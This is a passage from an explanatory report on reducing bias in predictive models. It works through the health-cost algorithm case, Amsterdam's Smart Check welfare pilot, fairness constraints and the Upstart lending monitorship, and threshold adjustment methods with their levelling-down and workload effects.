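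The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version with the same inputs and training process but a target that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the original target caused most of the excess, but the test used old records, so it does not show how many more Black patients got help.

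New York regulators reacted within days of the study. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), they told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business made the software, to stop using it or show that there was no problem. The company defended the product. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes the regulators' letter, which called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone intended them.

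*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) returned to the case to examine whether an alternative could improve on the algorithm in both fairness and accuracy. The answer depended on whether accuracy meant predicting cost or illness. A vendor that judges its product against the target used in training may therefore see no reason to change the product. Comparing targets need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three targets from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available.

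Sometimes nobody has recorded a better target. Many people with diabetes have never had a diagnosis, especially those with poor access to care. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that a model trained on diagnoses can get worse when it has insurance status as an extra input. The likely reason is that uninsured people have fewer diagnoses, so the model treats a lack of insurance as a sign of health. (*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* investigates the same problem of choosing inputs in the health-cost case.)

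*Hierarchical Bayesian Models* addresses the bias by modeling diagnosis separately from illness, with a threshold for being diagnosed that depends on insurance. The corrected model predicted diabetes better than ordinary regression. But a developer has to get the size of the correction from outside the data, and a wrong guess would introduce a new bias.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and old records. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems. Amsterdam's welfare model is a rare case where outsiders could follow a debiased system from its training data to live decisions.

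When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

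Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's welfare model, drawing on documents and the people involved. The model was trained on data from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

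The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, told the city in March 2022 to drop the experiment. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city, which had already removed some inputs in response to the council's concerns, went ahead with the experiment.

For its first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The test measured the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the system, puts this share at 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch nationals. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western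 ones, and men 14% more often than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly investigating women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. In testing, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and one of them grew. The new model was even more likely than the old one to wrongly flag full-time parents.

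Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city stated in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also promised that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

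The live pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also referred more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying the applications that needed it.

| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
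| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women |

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council: "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

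### Why the correction did not last

The excess of flags probably came from the training data and the threshold. Investigators had found something worth investigating in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such data will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high, and the city flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports concludes that this threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise. A higher threshold would have spared many people an investigation, but it would not necessarily have removed the bias.

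Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The correction may have overshot. Nationality was not an input, so the weights could work only through the model's 15 inputs. If those inputs were less closely tied to nationality among the 2023 applicants than in the training data, the correction would have been too strong. Ionescu and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation. A type of model called a decision tree had almost no gap in missed cases before reweighting, but had a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterwards. Overshooting cannot easily explain the result by sex, however. In testing, the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often, so something else must have differed between the tests and the pilot.

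Investigators may have judged cases differently in the pilot than in the first bias test. A flag counts as wrongful only when an investigator decides that the application was in order, and the city admitted that such labels were open to interpretation. In the test, investigators re-examined cases with nothing at stake, whereas in the pilot they dealt with real applicants. The pilot's errors were skewed in the same direction as the caseworkers', for sex as well as nationality. That would make sense if investigators were quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals in live cases, since those groups would then have more "wrongful" flags no matter who did the flagging. This is conjecture, and testing it would require several investigators to judge the same files without knowing the applicants' sex or nationality.

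Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, or 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. Chance is less likely to explain both reversals, though it still could.

The records have gaps too. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual cases, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data. The city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match those it had published.

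Reweighting left the target unchanged, whatever caused the reversal. Smart Check still predicted what past investigators had considered worth investigating, and the weights only balanced those judgements between nationalities. Obermeyer and colleagues could switch to a better target because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results. Amsterdam had no equivalent data, and to get it, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of applicants to a consistent standard, including many people whom nobody suspected.

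### Whether Amsterdam was right to stop

Members of the Smart Check team wanted to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, although he accepted that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping was a decision to return to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than staff, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

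Opponents did not think a better model would have solved the problem. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, objected to judging people by data about past behaviour. Before the pilot, he had warned officials that correcting for nationality could still leave migrant women worse off, and that such combined effects would be hard to detect. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was unmoved by the finding about caseworkers, because the council had always said the existing process discriminated.

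Berkers and Chen are right that ending the pilot did nothing for the women and Dutch nationals whom caseworkers wrongly sent to investigators. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025, according to the Pulitzer Center story. Still, the city didn't need to hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers to justify ending the pilot. Smart Check put more people through investigations than the caseworkers had, and the share of investigations that found a problem barely rose. That would have been reason enough to stop even if every group had fared equally.

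De Koning's extra year of testing did not require live decisions either. The city could have kept scoring new applications without acting on the scores, while caseworkers did the screening as before. No applicant would have been investigated because of the model, and the city could have compared the model's scores with the caseworkers' screening. The pilot could not provide that comparison because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening altogether.

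## Training a model under a fairness constraint

Amsterdam's data scientists set their weights before training and found out afterwards how the model treated each group. A developer can instead add the gap in treatment between groups to the quantity that training minimises, so that every adjustment to the model accounts for it.

### Putting a price on the gap

Training normally minimises error alone. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

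loss = error + λ × unfairness

Unfairness can be any measure of the gap, such as the difference in selection rates. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which acts as a price. At λ = 0.2, training accepts up to 0.2 percentage points of extra error for each point it removes from the gap. Suppose a bank can train three models (the figures are invented):

| | Error | Gap in selection rates | Loss at λ = 0 | Loss at λ = 0.2 | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
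| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 10% | 22 points | 10.0 | 14.4 | 21.0 |
| Model Y | 11% | 12 points | 11.0 | 13.4 | 17.0 |
| Model Z | 14% | 2 points | 14.0 | 14.4 | 15.0 |

The model with the lowest loss is X when λ is 0, Y when it is 0.2 and Z when it is 0.5. Moving from X to Y narrows the gap by ten points and adds one point of error, while moving from Y to Z narrows it by another ten points but adds three points of error. Developers usually try several values of λ and compare the results. They can also set a fairness constraint, such as a gap of at most 5 points, and let the algorithm find the value of λ that meets it.

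A model can have a low penalty and still be unfair. A tiny adjustment to a model usually changes nobody's yes-or-no decision, so the gap in selection rates can't be used to work out which adjustments would narrow it. Developers therefore penalise a smoother measure, such as the difference in average scores, which can be close to zero while selection rates still differ. The penalty also falls if the bank refuses more people in group A, a form of levelling down that makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The error term is still based on the recorded outcome, so a model that predicts cost instead of illness will continue to do so at any λ.

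### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a second model to measure unfairness. The main model scores a batch of loan applicants. The second model, known as the adversary, receives only those scores and predicts which group each applicant belongs to. Training first adjusts the adversary to improve its predictions, then adjusts the main model to reduce this loss:

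loss = prediction error − λ × adversary's error

The main model's loss falls if it predicts repayment better or if its scores reveal less about group membership. Training alternates over many batches between adjusting the main model and adjusting the adversary, which tries to predict an applicant's group from those scores. If 70% of applicants belong to group A, the adversary can be right 70% of the time by always answering A, and it can do no better once the scores reveal nothing about group membership.

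This version pushes the model towards demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, the method pushes towards equalized odds, because scores then have to be similar across groups only among people who repaid and, separately, among people who defaulted. The method suits models that learn in small steps, chiefly neural networks. A weak adversary's failure to predict people's groups can be falsely reassuring, since a stronger one might still predict them from the same scores.

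### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 method turns a constrained training problem into a series of ordinary ones with weighted examples, so it works with almost any training software that accepts example weights.

Suppose a bank has equal numbers of past applicants from two groups and wants a gap in selection rates of at most 2 points. It trains an ordinary model, which approves 22 points more of group A. The algorithm then sets a price, λ, on the gap. With groups of equal size, each approval in group A now costs 2λ and each approval in group B earns 2λ, while a wrong decision still costs 1. At λ = 0.1 the costs are:

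| Past applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Cheaper decision | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, repaid | 0.2 | 1 | Approve | 0.8 |
| Group A, defaulted | 1.2 | 0 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Group B, repaid | −0.2 | 1 | Approve | 1.2 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.8 | 0 | Refuse | 0.8 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. The bank retrains the model with these weights and measures the gap again. The algorithm raises λ if the gap is still above the limit and lowers it if the model has overshot. This adjusts the weights after each round, whereas Kamiran and Calders' formula sets them once. If λ rises above 0.5, the lower-cost decision flips for two of the rows. Training then treats group B's defaulters as people the bank should have approved and group A's reliable payers as people it should have refused.

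The rounds produce many models, some with a gap above the limit and some below. The method keeps a mixture of them and picks one at random for each applicant, so the limit holds on average. Two applicants with identical records can therefore get different answers, which a lender would find hard to justify to the one it refused. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a range of penalties for exceeding the limit and returns a single model.

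### Searching among models of similar accuracy

A developer can also leave the training objective alone, train many models and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups among those that are accurate enough. In lending, for example, income, rent and time in a job all help predict whether someone will repay, so a model that relies mainly on income may be about as accurate as one that relies mainly on rent. But the two models will make mistakes about different people and may approve different shares of each group.

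Limited data also makes it hard to tell which model is best. An error rate of 10% measured on 10,000 people has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so another sample could easily reverse the order of two models at 10.0% and 10.2%. Ordinary training produces one of these models for reasons unrelated to the gap between groups, such as its settings or random starting point.

American lending law gave lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act dates from the 1970s, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, borrowed the idea of disparate impact from employment law. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* quotes the official commentary, under which a lender had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by "means that are less disparate in their impact". In 1997 a federal bank regulator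 applied this test to credit scoring, where a lender might replace one input with another that predicted about as well. Machine learning made it possible to generate many alternative models, and in 2023 an official at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) called rigorous searches for less discriminatory ones "a critical component" of compliance.

Neither regulators nor courts said how much accuracy a lender had to give up. In court, the plaintiff also had to show that a better alternative existed, although usually only the vendor had the data and code to look for one.

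### The search at Upstart

Upstart runs a lending platform for banks and investors. Its model predicts default and early repayment partly from where borrowers studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar borrowers who had attended other colleges. Upstart disputed this but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. That December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have the law firm Relman Colfax test the model and publish its findings.

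Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, sex or age, although the tests could not cover combinations of inputs that the model forms internally. The firm also compared approval rates, using estimates of applicants' race. It treated an impact ratio below 0.90 as a meaningful disparity, which is stricter than the 0.80 used in the four-fifths rule. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90, in each of three quarters between early 2021 and early 2022. Gaps in interest rates were too small to meet the firm's threshold.

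Relman Colfax searched for alternative models by varying the combination of inputs and the training settings. It examined two of the resulting models in detail and compared them with the existing one.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
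| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Both models raised approval rates for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. Model 2 predicted default as accurately as the existing model did, which suggests that its extra error came mainly from predicting early repayment. Model 4 would have refused fewer people who would repay but lent to more who would default.

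The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which favours the existing model. In a separate check, all three models predicted too many defaults. The training data also lacked outcomes for applicants Upstart had refused, which limits all three models.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. The firm instead recommended that Upstart search for alternatives at each update and adopt any that were accurate enough.

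### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). Upstart tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternative models when a disparity ratio falls below 0.90. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how accurate an alternative model had to be to be acceptable.

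Upstart checks a model by dividing its data into parts and testing the model on each part in turn after training it on the others. From the variation in error across five parts, Relman Colfax calculated that the average error on similar data would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. It proposed accepting any alternative model whose error fell within that range, arguing that Upstart had accepted the same uncertainty when it deployed the original.

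Upstart instead tests both models on the same parts of the data and measures the difference between them. This detects smaller differences, because a part with unusually hard cases raises both models' errors and so changes the difference between them much less. Upstart also argued that it depends on lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether an alternative is less accurate. Relman Colfax asked whether the difference would matter in practice, and had some evidence that it might not. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on data from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. However, the experiment used a simplified model whose inputs were chosen partly using data from the later period.

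The proposed range is still an odd measure of business need, because it depends on how much testing the vendor does. With the 15 or more parts that Upstart normally uses, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would barely qualify. A vendor that tested more thoroughly would have to give up less accuracy. A limit based on defaults or profits would avoid this problem. Some lenders already use a fixed tolerance, such as the 5% loss of performance at which they would rebuild a model anyway.

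Requiring exactly equal performance has a worse drawback. Developers have already tuned the existing model for the chosen error measure, so a fairer model will often perform at least slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax warns that lenders who insist on equality would rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative.

Upstart developed its own search based on adversarial debiasing. Citing operating costs, it planned to use the search for disparities in approvals only when a ratio fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax did not validate the search. Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme, which would have offered lower rates to disadvantaged applicants based on their neighbourhood. Relman Colfax and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the programme.

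### The legal duty after 2026

The CFPB has since removed the main legal reason for such searches. Its amended Regulation B, in force since 21 July 2026, no longer recognises disparate impact. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the CFPB expected the change to lower compliance costs but had no data to estimate by how much, and it accepted that some consumers might face greater barriers to credit.

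Opponents have filed two lawsuits. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, reports that the plaintiffs in the first did not ask the court to suspend the rule and that written arguments will continue until January 2027. Public Citizen's *Groups Sue CFPB to Block Dismantling of Fair and Affordable Credit Protections* lists Relman Colfax among their lawyers and BLDS, which worked on the Upstart tests, among the plaintiffs, so the Upstart monitor's team now has a stake in the legal question. Rouzer (2026), writing for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the second suit also challenges new limits on special purpose credit programmes.

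Other laws still give some lenders a reason to search. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, though the Mortgage Bankers Association considers it an unlawful push towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

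### Whether the constraint holds in use

A model that meets a fairness constraint in training may violate it on new people, partly by chance. If a bank approves half of a group and checks this on 200 people, the measured selection rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Meeting a 2-point limit on the gap between groups in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that the model will meet it for the next 200 applicants. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest gap that a test can detect when planning audits, and this calculation is just as important when a developer chooses a constraint.

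Larger samples don't help if the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a model approves 80% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones, and half the applicants in both group A and group B are salaried. Both groups then have a selection rate of 60%. If the salaried share of group B's applicants falls to 30% the next year, its selection rate drops to 52%, even though the model hasn't changed.

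There is little evidence from deployed systems. Amsterdam's correction did not hold up in the pilot, but it used reweighting rather than a constraint. At Upstart, the approval ratio for Hispanic applicants went from favourable in early 2021 to mildly unfavourable a year later, though the model may have changed as well as the applicants. Relman Colfax's experiment with later loans compared only accuracy, so it does not show whether the fairer model would have kept its smaller gap. Deployers therefore need to keep measuring the gap on live decisions.

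### Who uses these methods and who can apply them

Free software makes the methods easy to obtain. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, found 62 open-source fairness tools, but developers had updated only 32% of them within the past year. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that used any of 13 such libraries. They identified 204 among 1,885 candidates, and some of those were only learning exercises. Training-time methods, particularly fairness constraints, were the most common way of reducing bias in these projects.

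These counts cover only public code, so they exclude any private use of the tools by banks or employers. Das and colleagues also read 4,212 posts in the libraries' discussion pages. Users often did not know what fairness meant for their problem, or how to check the result after applying a method.

A fairness constraint is adequate when the target and the recorded outcomes are sound and the gap comes from how the model uses its inputs. Whoever applies it needs the training data, the code and the means to retrain the model. They also need to know or estimate each past applicant's group, even if the law forbids using it as an input. Vendors usually have most of this, but a deployer that buys a finished model does not.

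Upstart's partner banks shared one model but had different applicants, prices and approval rules. A fairness constraint could therefore hold across all of Upstart's applicants but fail at a single bank. That bank could change its own approval rules but could not retrain the model.

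## Adjusting scores and thresholds when the model cannot be changed

A bank that shares a vendor's model with other lenders can't retrain it, but the bank still decides how to use its scores. At this stage, post-processing methods can set a separate threshold for each group or overturn some of the model's answers.

To set the thresholds, the deployer needs records of past cases that show each person's score, group and actual outcome. It does not need the training data, the inputs or the model's code. It then needs only the score and group of each new person. The group can be the hardest of these to find out. A developer can use group membership during training and leave it out of the finished model, but a group threshold works only if the deployer knows each applicant's group and may legally act on it. US employers, for example, may not set different pass marks by race or sex.

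### Finding error rates that both groups can reach

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to reach equalized odds this way. Their method starts with a curve for each group. Every threshold gives a group two rates, the share of its reliable payers who get a loan and the share of its defaulters who do. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold produces the curve. Here are three points from the curves of two invented groups:

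| Threshold | Group A: reliable payers approved | Group A: defaulters approved | Group B: reliable payers approved | Group B: defaulters approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 450 | 95% | 50% | 90% | 55% |
| 600 | 80% | 20% | 65% | 20% |
| 750 | 50% | 5% | 30% | 5% |

With a threshold of 600 for everyone, the bank approves 20% of defaulters in both groups, but 80% of reliable payers in group A and only 65% in group B. Because the scores predict repayment better for group A, no threshold would let the bank approve 80% of group B's reliable payers and only 20% of its defaulters. No single threshold can match group A to group B's rates either, because if the bank raised group A's threshold enough to approve only 65% of its reliable payers, it would also approve fewer than 20% of its defaulters.

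The bank can bring group A to those rates by mixing two thresholds at random. It approves everyone above 750, refuses everyone below 450 and gives each person in between a one-in-three chance of approval, which is the same as using the lower threshold a third of the time. A third of 95% plus two-thirds of 50% is 65%, and a third of 50% plus two-thirds of 5% is 20%. The error rates now match, but a group A applicant who scored 740 may be refused while another who scored 460 gets a loan.

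The bank does not need to randomise if it operates where the two curves cross, although that point may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error. It also does not need to randomise if it accepts a weaker standard called equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. The bank could then keep group A's threshold at 600 and lower group B's until it approved 80% of reliable payers there too, but it would also approve about 40% of group B's defaulters.

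Hardt and colleagues compared these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They assumed that a lender profits from a loan when the borrower's chance of avoiding default is above 82%, and calculated how much of the maximum profit each rule would preserve.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
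| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Default meant falling 90 days behind on any debt, so the figures illustrate the rules and do not estimate a real lender's losses. Among borrowers who would not default, Black borrowers were much less likely than white borrowers to qualify under a single threshold. Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because the scores were most accurate for white borrowers, and equalized odds required the lender to give up that extra accuracy.

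Hardt and colleagues regard the lender's lost profit as a useful incentive, since the lender can reduce the loss by improving its predictions for the groups it predicts worst. The incentive is weaker when the lender has bought the model, because the lender loses the profit but the vendor has the means to improve the predictions. Hardt and colleagues also advise using post-processing only when better inputs and more data are no longer an option.

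The method uses only scores, groups and outcomes, which aren't enough to explain why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues describe two models. One uses an input such as the language spoken at home, which indicates a person's group but doesn't otherwise help predict repayment. The other uses wealth, which affects repayment directly and differs between groups. They show that the scores, groups and outcomes can have exactly the same statistics in both cases, so a deployer with only that data cannot tell whether the model is profiling people by group.

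If a vendor supplies only yes-or-no answers, the method still works, but only by overturning some of them at random. The model used by the bank in this report's first table approved 90% of group A's reliable payers and 30% of its defaulters, compared with 80% and 20% in group B. These rates become 82% and 27% in both groups if the bank refuses a random one in eleven of the group A applicants the model approved, and approves a random one in eleven of the group B applicants the model refused. About 65 reliable payers in group A would lose their loans. In group B, 40 more people would get loans, but only 11 of them would repay.

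### Relabelling borderline cases

Reject-option classification changes a model's decisions only where its predictions are least certain. As *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes it, the method gives everyone from the disadvantaged group within a band around the threshold the favourable result, and everyone from the advantaged group in that band the unfavourable one. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, credits the idea to Kamiran and colleagues.

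Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and sets the band for relabelling at 40% to 60%. It now approves people in the disadvantaged group above 40% and people in the advantaged group above 60%. Relabelling the whole band is therefore the same as setting a separate threshold for each group. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) expresses the rule through the costs of errors. With this band, wrongly refusing someone from the disadvantaged group counts as 1.5 times as bad as wrongly approving them. For the advantaged group, wrongly approving someone counts as 1.5 times as bad as wrongly refusing them.

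The rule can be applied without known outcomes, but checking its effect on errors requires them. It isn't set to reach a particular gap between groups, so widening the band changes more decisions and may overcorrect. The rule also depends on someone correctly identifying the disadvantaged group.

### Levelling down

The 65 reliable payers in group A were refused loans only to make the error rates match. This is levelling down, because refusing them did nothing for group B.

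In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue against closing gaps in error rates by making predictions worse for the better-served group. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can flag more borderline Black patients, which finds more cancers but sends more healthy people for scans. If a gap remains once further false alarms would be unacceptable, the hospital can close it only by missing more cancers in white patients, which would not help Black patients.

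This can happen without anyone intending it. Parity does not specify the level at which groups should be equal, and a system that refuses everyone satisfies it. Developers therefore look for the most accurate system that is equal enough. Changing decisions in borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases, so the most accurate option is usually to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360. One example used the reductions method and the other used reweighting, so the problem is not limited to post-processing. Reports of fairness tests often give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate, so readers cannot see the pattern.

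They also object that levelling down can insult the people it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access only because nobody could use the pools. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this kind of equality preserves the old hierarchy, and that closing a measured gap this way wastes a chance to address its causes.

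They do accept some exceptions. A college that has spent lavishly on men's sports may have to cut that budget to fund women's teams properly. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, which put pressure on the state to extend the right. But they think developers of fair algorithms rarely have such a justification, or even notice that they need one.

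Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. If the bank set out to approve at least 85% of reliable payers in each group, it would leave group A at 90% and lower group B's threshold until that group rose from 80% to 85%. Refusing more people in group A would not help it meet the minimum. Closing a gap entirely in this way usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does, because the system has to change decisions it made with more confidence.

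The argument is strongest in cases like cancer detection, where finding one patient's tumour doesn't prevent the hospital from finding another's. It is weaker for a care programme with a fixed number of places, since admitting more patients from one group means turning away others. In lending, raising group B's approvals would also mean more loans to people who cannot repay them, and a default can harm the borrower as well as the bank.

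### How threshold adjustment compares with other methods

Because post-processing is so simple, many researchers assumed that more elaborate methods would preserve more accuracy. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this by training about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The tasks included predicting income and public health insurance coverage. The methods included the reductions method, another fairness constraint and two ways of altering the training data.

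Cruz and Hardt suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair in two ways. Post-processing usually had to equalise error rates exactly, while other methods could leave a small gap. The other methods also often started from a different and sometimes better model. They fixed the first problem by calculating the best thresholds for any permitted gap. For the second, they took each fairness-constrained model and chose new group thresholds that maximised its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This "unprocessing" showed how good the model's underlying scores were.

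They then took the single model with the best scores on each dataset and adjusted its thresholds. At every size of gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. The reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Permitting a small gap could also remove the need for randomisation. In one of their examples, fixed thresholds were enough once the groups' error rates were allowed to differ by five percentage points.

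This is strong evidence for tables of facts about people, the kind of data most lending and welfare models use. The experiments did not cover images, text, or fairness measures other than equalized odds. On three of the five census tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with one of the fairness methods, so those methods can still be worth trying to improve predictions. The result is of little use to a deployer that cannot lawfully set thresholds by race.

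Cruz and Hardt do not address which gap to close or how closing it affects people. A study in Ontario three years later examined those effects. It compared output-adjustment methods only with each other, so it does not challenge Cruz and Hardt's ranking, but it gives reasons to doubt that a deployer can safely apply such methods to a purchased system.

### An early-warning system at an Ontario college

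Many colleges buy software that predicts which new students will not finish their course, so that advisors can offer help early. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what a college could do about bias in such a system if it could not change the model. They used 168,550 first-semester records from a public college in Ontario. Since they could not experiment on the vendor's system, they built a replica of the same general type and then treated it as fixed. They tested six methods on 42,138 records that they had not used to train the model or set up the methods.

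The system can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a student who would have completed the course anyway, which wastes an advisor's time and may stigmatise the student. Or it can miss a student who will not complete, who then gets no call from an advisor. (The study counts "predicted to succeed" as the positive result, so its "false positives" are these missed students.)

One method was designed to close a gap between men and women. Of the students who would complete, the replica correctly recognised 96.6% of the women and 93.1% of the men. The method nearly eliminated the gap by predicting success for almost everyone, which raised these figures to 99.8% and 99.5%. Among students who would not complete, the share the system missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. The method took about 4,800 students off the advisors' list, and the published rates imply that roughly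 3,400 of them would not complete.

Two of the other methods changed very little. One looked for a better single threshold for everyone, and the other recalibrated the scores separately for each group. The remaining three had larger effects on the gap between domestic and international students:

| | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Domestic non-completers missed | International non-completers missed |
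| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adjustment | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Bias mitigation | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Equal selection rates | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

The system already predicted success more often for international students than for domestic students, and the reject option and bias mitigation both widened that difference. McConvey and colleagues had programmed both methods to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged, and there were fewer international students than domestic ones. Bias mitigation uses a stand-in model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then corrects the predictions that seem to depend on group membership. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Based on the published rates, about 580 of those students would not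 complete their studies, so the "favourable" correction took away their chance of early help.

The equal selection method set a separate threshold for each group, aiming to predict success for half of the students in each. It missed far fewer struggling students because it flagged about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues give the example of a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, where each advisor would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. They chose the 50% target themselves, but they treat the resulting workload as a failure of the method. A college able to support 15% of its students could have aimed to flag 15% of each group. The study did not test that version, which would have missed many more struggling students than the version with the 50% target.

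### Choosing whom to help

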